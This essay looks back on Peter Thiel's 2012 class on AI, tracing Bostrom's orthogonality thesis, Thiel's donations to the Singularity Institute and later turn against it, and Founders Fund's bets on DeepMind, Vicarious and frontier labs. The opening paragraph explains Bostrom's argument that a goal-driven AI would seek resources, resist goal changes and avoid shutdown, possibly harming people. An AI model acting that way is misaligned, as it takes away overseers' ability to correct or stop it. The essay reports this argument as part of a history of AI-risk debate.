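The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*, published in 2012. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom then argued that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. A machine with the pi goal has reasons to get more computers, prevent anyone from changing its goal and avoid being switched off, and it could harm people in the process without hating them.

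Brown and Bostrom both started from the idea that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness. Brown inferred that AI would be neutral, while Bostrom inferred that it would be dangerous unless somebody gave it the right goals. They differed over volition, because Bostrom's argument applies only to machines that pursue goals. If people could build Brown's oracle and were content to leave it as one, much of the danger would go away. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had made a similar case in a critique of the Singularity Institute on 11 May 2012, less than three weeks before the class. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between an AI that acts and a "tool" that only gives people information.

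Later AI supports Brown's view that an oracle is possible, but not his view of what people would do with it. A language model trained only to predict text is quite close to his oracle. Developers then trained such models to carry out instructions and connected them to other software, because customers wanted finished work as well as answers. By 2026 people routinely used them as agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Whether these agents have volition depends on how the word is defined, but they choose steps towards a goal, which is enough for Bostrom's argument to apply. They can also discuss right and wrong competently, which Brown thought an AI might be unable to do. This does not contradict Bostrom's thesis, because a machine could understand morality perfectly well and not act on it.

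Jonas was right that an AI wouldn't necessarily be able to build better AI. But by late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of their research, which made his doubt much less reassuring. People still directed that work, so it was not yet the runaway process that worried the institute.

He was less perceptive about who would build it. Dario Amodei joined a phone call in 2011 at the start of a correspondence about the institute's work, according to Timelines, and later became chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Tuddenham reported in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (2026) that Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow the pace at which models gain new abilities so that safety work could catch up. As Brown had forecast, gains came in a few areas at a time, over more than a decade,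 but Amodei evidently didn't think people were adjusting fast enough.

### The reaction on LessWrong

Some readers on LessWrong were unconvinced by Brown's talk of bombs and viruses. One commenter didn't believe anyone working on AI treated it that way. They hoped researchers would stop at the first signs of a breakthrough, add safety features before going further, and keep the results from more reckless groups. Others doubted secrecy could work. One compared it to the government's failed attempts to keep cryptography from citizens, though another thought even a futile attempt might slow things down.

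Commenters also argued about why Thiel was funding both the institute and Vicarious. One thought he was hedging his bets and considered this at least inconsistent. Another replied that Thiel was playing a repeated game and knew little about which approach mattered most, so it made sense to spread his money, see what happened and give more wisely later.

The second explanation is plausible, since investors learn things about a company that outsiders don't. But investing also helps the company build AI sooner, which is harmful if the institute is right about the danger. Thiel could have reconciled the investment with his donation to safety research if he thought that Vicarious was too far from strong AI to be dangerous, or that its founders would be unusually careful. The notes don't include either argument.

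### What Thiel gave the institute

Thiel first supported the institute by matching up to $100,000 in donations during a fundraiser that ran from December 2005 to February 2006. He joined its board of advisers that February. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* reports that he also provided half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. Timelines reports that his support continued until 2015.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 in total donations from the Thiel Foundation. Only four donors have given more, and one of them, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is ahead by $4,447. The other three started giving after Thiel stopped, so the LessWrong member was probably right to guess in 2012 that Thiel was the main donor.

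### Thiel's later views

In 2016 Thiel still took the problem seriously, at least as a hypothetical. He told Kristol that if someone built a mind able to outwit any human, it would be like extraterrestrials landing, and people would ask whether it was friendly before they asked what it would do to the unemployment rate. He also said that anyone in Silicon Valley who believed such a machine was coming soon had no idea how to make it safe. But he was "far more worried" about a lack of good technology than about evil technology, and suspected that the excitement over AI was partly a symptom of stagnation elsewhere.

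By the time Thiel spoke at the Oxford Union, a debating society, he had turned against the institute. The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes this part of his talk. Thiel said the institute had originally wanted faster progress with a little caution, but by 2015 had gone from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits, to something "Luddite". As confirmation, he read from an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

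Thiel was right that the institute had become much gloomier. But it was already concerned with safety when he first gave it money, since friendliness was part of its official purpose. He also didn't explain what was wrong with its reasons. A LessWrong post about the talk, *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, complained that he offered no direct arguments against AI risk and had badly misquoted a paper by Bostrom.

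Thiel gave a better argument in February 2024, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Political Theology*. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that apocalyptic fears about AI deserved to be taken seriously, but that any list of such risks should include a totalitarian world government, which he found at least as scary. This is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict AI everywhere, because somebody would have to enforce the restrictions. The argument doesn't show that AI is safe, and it has less force against national laws or a treaty limited to the most powerful systems.

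That August he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he disliked the effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety, but thought they and the Luddites were "winning the arguments". The post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) transcribes the exchange. Thiel said that AI's supporters in Silicon Valley were doing a bad job of convincing people that AI would be good for them. If humans were headed for the glue factory like a horse, he added, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too". This was close to his 2012 remarks about monkeys and mice.

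He then began describing advocates of caution in religious terms. In a lecture in September 2025, according to Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg. In an essay for the religious magazine *First Things* the next year, he imagined an Antichrist who appeals to safety and existential risk to justify sweeping authority. Fortune (2026) noted that this figure looked exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel.

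In June 2026, Thiel said that Pope Leo XIV was inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation, as Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. According to Asia Times, he reasoned that such thinking could cause the United States to lose the race with China. He had been less sure of this when he spoke with Rogan, suggesting that China's leaders might restrain AI themselves for fear of losing control, and that China might not even be in the race.

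Thiel gave two more closed-door lectures in Nashville that autumn. In recordings obtained by Politico, he said that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", and accused Barack Obama and the pope of exploiting AI's unpopularity. By then, Amodei's call to slow down had supporters whom Thiel couldn't easily dismiss as enemies of technology. Tuddenham noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, had both publicly backed it.

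## Was AI worth investing in, and how did Founders Fund's bets turn out?

Thiel argued that AI was a better bet than biotechnology, partly because so few people in 2012 thought so. Founders Fund's clearest early gain from AI came from DeepMind, a London company that doesn't appear in Masters's notes for the class. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the fund's share of the price was probably around $164 million. Larger companies also bought Vicarious and Prior Knowledge, but it isn't clear that the fund profited from either.

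### AI or biotech?

Thiel began by admitting that it might be too early for AI. In *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel’s CS183* he lists good ideas that failed because they were too early, such as the smartphones of 1999, and says that even Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was probably a bit early. Most people would have picked biotech, the subject of the previous class, over AI because its new methods seemed nearly ready for use in humans, while AI looked much further off.

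He thought AI had an engineering advantage over biology. Biology, he said, is like a recipe. You add food and water and "bake for 9 months", and if the cake goes wrong, you can't learn from the cookbook how to fix it. AI was closer to a blueprint, which an engineer can change or redraw from scratch. The comparison no longer fits well, because training a neural network is also like following a recipe. Engineers choose the ingredients and the method, wait weeks or months, and often can't tell from the code why the result goes wrong. But they can change something and try again without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, so they still have some of the freedom he described.

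He also thought AI was much cheaper and faster to develop than drugs. A new drug took ten years and $1.3 billion, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 4,000 people. An AI project might cost $1 million or several million, but not $1 billion. Someone could work on AI in a basement without anyone coming after them, but would get into a lot of trouble for making Ebola there.

His remaining argument was that AI was out of favour. He sorted ideas by whether many people were exploring them and whether most people believed in them. Biotech scored high on both, which he called the worst position, and AI scored low on both. As evidence of biotech's popularity, he cited the Santa Clara audience's unanimous support for his prediction about biology, which he said should perhaps make people nervous. By the same logic, the 92 per cent vote against electric cars meant there was one less reason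 to be pessimistic about them.

But the audience was right about the cars. The predictions covered the next five years, and in 2017 nearly all new cars still ran on petrol or diesel. An idea's unpopularity is poor evidence that it is true. Unpopularity matters to an investor mainly because it keeps the price low, so the bet pays more if the idea turns out to be correct.

Thiel suspected that biotech and AI might both have hidden limits. His biotech example was telomerase, an enzyme that helps cells keep dividing. People who want to live longer might try to keep it active, but cells that divide without limit start to look like cancer, so reducing ageing might increase cancer and vice versa. In AI, the limit might be code too complicated for anyone to understand. He offered no evidence that either limit was real, and since both fields might have one, this was no reason to prefer AI to biotech.

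He ended the comparison with a story about PayPal, which once offered its employees the chance to have their bodies frozen after death. The sales party went well until the policies wouldn't print. He said that perhaps the way to make biotech work was to push harder on AI. This turned out to be a fairly good prediction. By 2020 DeepMind had built a system that accurately predicted the shapes of proteins, and the work later won a share of the Nobel Prize in chemistry.

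Founders Fund didn't choose between them either. *No Rivals*, a history of the firm (Gabriele, 2025), includes the cancer-drug company Stemcentrx among the fund's investments. Brian Slingerland of Stemcentrx had been a guest at the biotech class. The drug maker AbbVie bought Stemcentrx for $5.8 billion in 2016, before the company's main drug failed in trials. At that price, a 3 per cent stake would have brought in more than the fund's entire holding in DeepMind did.

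### How the guests planned to make money

Thiel asked the panel whether AI was a science project with no applications yet. Brown answered that he and George had worked out the steps towards AI and found that many were commercially valuable. A program that could recognise any object would be worth a lot even if the company got no further. Vicarious could therefore ask investors to pay for the first milestone, rather than for unlimited money and 15 years.

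Brown thought a bold claim needed proof along the way, so someone pitching a time machine might start by sending a shoe back in time. He also preferred investors who could judge the technology themselves. When the software company Trilogy was raising its first round, venture capitalists asked professors about its approach and were told it would never work. Brown called this an expensive mistake for the investors. Jonas's answer to venture capitalists' disappointment with AI was to tackle smaller problems. McGrew doubted that any easy problems were left. He called Palantir's approach "medium-hanging fruit", and Palantir had still needed three years to find a paying customer.

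To recruit engineers who might otherwise build mobile apps, Brown asked them what they cared about and what test a machine should pass on the way to strong AI. He then compared their tests with Vicarious's plan and its progress so far. He said few people were working on strong AI because academics had an incentive to make only small improvements and most companies wanted to make money right away. He was wrong to dismiss academics, since AlexNet came out of a university that autumn.

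A student asked what would protect Vicarious from competitors if it succeeded. Brown said its development process would. The Wright brothers had worked up from kites to gliders to a powered aeroplane, and somebody who copied their kite wouldn't know which experiment to run next. Thiel wasn't satisfied and compared the problem to opening the first pizza restaurant in Palo Alto, which others would soon copy. Brown then added network effects. The best image-recognition service would attract the most users, and their data would improve it, which would attract more users. By the time anyone copied the first version, Vicarious would have moved on to hearing and language.

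Jonas agreed that a lead could build on itself, but he also gave a reason not to rely on one. Once people know something is possible, he said, "the search space contracts dramatically", because they can stop trying approaches that lead nowhere. He also doubted that other countries would respect American patents 20 years later. He guessed that 200 people, or conservatively 2,000, had the skill and enthusiasm to do what his company was attempting, and thought it very unlikely that they were all working on the same problems in the same way.

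Later events mostly supported Jonas's warning. Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that DeepMind was far ahead of OpenAI in 2016 and didn't really worry about it until ChatGPT came out. *Book Review*, a review of the biography on the blog Millicosm, named eight companies whose models had overtaken Google's best by mid-2026. Brown's protection was weak because the people who know the process can leave. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, left Google to help start OpenAI, and the inventors of the transformer left too.

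Thiel also asked the guests whether anyone else was working on the same thing, and how they would know. He had backed DeepMind, which had the same goal as Vicarious, two years earlier, but in Masters's account he didn't mention it.

### What happened to Vicarious and Prior Knowledge

Founders Fund already owned shares in Vicarious when the class met. It had led the company's first institutional funding round, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz* (2012). Brown had also been an entrepreneur in residence at the fund, a post venture firms give to people planning their next company. Thiel was therefore questioning someone whose work he knew well and had a financial interest in.

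On 21 August 2012, about 12 weeks after the class, Vicarious (2012) announced a further $15 million in funding. Good Ventures, the investment firm of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led the round. Founders Fund also invested, though only the timing connects its investment to the class. Thiel said in the announcement that Vicarious was bringing closer "a future where computers perceive, imagine, and reason just like humans".

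Vicarious later turned to robots. It described its aim as artificial general intelligence for robots when it raised $50 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures. By 2022 its products were doing jobs such as picking, packing and stacking goods on pallets. That year Alphabet's Intrinsic bought Vicarious. Most of the team joined Phoenix at Intrinsic, and a smaller group went with George to DeepMind. In March 2026 Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google, as TechCentral.ie's *Alphabet buys back robotics company Intrinsic* (2026) reported.

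IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* says Vicarious had raised a total of $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, but gives no sale price. The investors as a group profited only if Intrinsic paid more than $250 million. Founders Fund had bought some of its shares early, when they were presumably cheap, but later investors in start-ups often have the right to get their money back first. Founders Fund's return could therefore have been anything from a loss to a decent gain.

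Brown's plan to sell the steps towards AI helped Vicarious raise money for a decade. It worked less well as a way of earning money because, although image recognition was a valuable milestone to choose, deep learning soon made many companies good at it.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, bought Prior Knowledge the day before Thanksgiving, less than six months after the class. Prior Knowledge's Veritable service was to shut down on 5 December. VentureBeat didn't report a price or name any investors, so its report doesn't show whether Founders Fund had a stake.

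### DeepMind

Thiel's donations to the Singularity Institute indirectly led him to DeepMind, which Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. The founders had little hope of raising money for this in London. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference in San Francisco, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The Millicosm review takes this account of how they met Thiel from Mallaby's book. The Indian newspaper DT Next and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credit Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind's founders meet their first major backer, so his part is fairly well established.

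Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel invited him back the next day to hear about the company. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) puts the investment that followed at about $2.25 million. Mallaby put it at $2 million for half the company, and said nobody else was "crazy enough" to invest when the first product was clearly more than ten years away. The deal is the best evidence for Thiel's argument about unpopular ideas, because he got such a large share for so little money.

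When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of its 16,406,358 shares, or 27.4 per cent, according to company records. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* values this stake at $164 million, based on a reported price of $600 million for the company. Mallaby's price of $658 million would make it $180 million. Either figure could be too high, since employees may have held options that entitled them to part of the money. The fund owned more shares than any one founder but fewer than the three founders together, who owned about 5 million, so Pulse's headline needs correcting.

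If the original $2.25 million paid for all the fund's shares, they returned about 73 times their cost. That figure is probably too high, because the fund may have bought more shares after 2010. Accounts of the first investment describe it as Thiel's, but the company records list the fund, so it's unclear how much of the money was his own. The $164 million belonged to the fund and its investors, and only part would have gone to Thiel.

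Thiel then stopped investing. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, says that by late 2012 he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found the second reason bizarre, and it is hard to reconcile with the class, where Thiel had told students only months earlier that AI was unpopular and underexplored. Mallaby gave a different explanation at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that Thiel's partners had lost patience and wanted to know where the product was. Both explanations could be true, since Thiel may have objected to the price and his partners to the lack of a product.

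Hassabis hated spending so much of his time looking for money, which helped persuade him to sell DeepMind to Google. Founders Fund made an excellent return on the sale but no longer had a stake in DeepMind. The fund might not have done better if DeepMind had stayed independent, though. Mallaby said that Google went on to spend nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research, and an independent DeepMind would have had to find that money elsewhere.

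### Palantir, SpaceX and the later AI bets

Palantir brought the fund far more money than DeepMind did. Gabriele reports that Founders Fund made 18.5 times its investment and paid out $3.1 billion to its investors, which implies that it had put in roughly $170 million. These figures exclude the shares Thiel held personally as a co-founder. Palantir went public in 2020 and was worth around $400 billion by the end of 2025. Part of that growth came after it began selling software built around large language models in 2023. McGrew had presented Palantir as the alternative to strong AI, but the company benefited greatly from other companies' attempts to build strong AI.

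Founders Fund's most successful investment was in the rocket company SpaceX. Bao Yilong's Chinese-language article *如果SpaceX失败，这个基金就不存在了* ("If SpaceX had failed, this fund wouldn't exist", 2026) reports that the fund invested about $600 million in the company over nearly 20 years. Just before SpaceX went public in June 2026, the fund's stake of about 3 per cent was worth more than $50 billion at the planned share price. SpaceX had merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, that February, so the fund acquired a large interest in AI through an investment it had made for other reasons.

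It also bought into the leading AI companies directly. Thiel was one of the original donors who together pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, when it was a non-profit. The donation was his own money and brought him no shares. Founders Fund bought shares in OpenAI in 2023, at a valuation of just under $30 billion. In September 2025 it led a round of more than $400 million for Cognition, which makes a programming agent called Devin, at a valuation of $10.2 billion. In February 2026 it was one of several firms that helped lead a $30 billion round for Anthropic, at a valuation of $380 billion. The fund contributed only part of the money in these two rounds.

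None of these later investments followed from Thiel's argument in the class. By 2023 AI was the most popular idea in venture capital, the position he had given biotech in 2012. The fund was now paying high prices for companies that many other investors also wanted, and relying on those companies to grow enough to justify the prices.

### Did AI stay cheap and unregulated?

Thiel was right that AI work was cheap to start. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet at home on two gaming graphics cards. But DeepMind lost £54.3 million in 2015, mostly because of its payroll, and Vicarious spent years and much of its $250 million without reaching general intelligence. Thiel's claim that AI wouldn't cost $1 billion was soon wrong for any company that hoped to lead the field.

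By 2026 it was wrong by a factor of hundreds. That November, Fortune reported that Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which would fund nearly 700 new drugs at $1.3 billion each. The comparison is a little unfair, because the commitments cover several years and much of the computing will serve paying customers, whose fees brought Anthropic $17 billion in the third quarter. Even so, a frontier AI company now needs far more capital than a biotech firm with one drug.

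The claim about regulation stayed true for longer. Governments passed few laws aimed at AI until the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. In October 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system.

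AI regulation is still much lighter than drug regulation. Anthropic could offer its two models again after 19 days, while a drug company may spend years on trials before it can sell a drug. The American controls also target the most advanced models, so a person working on AI in a basement has little more to fear from regulation than in 2012.
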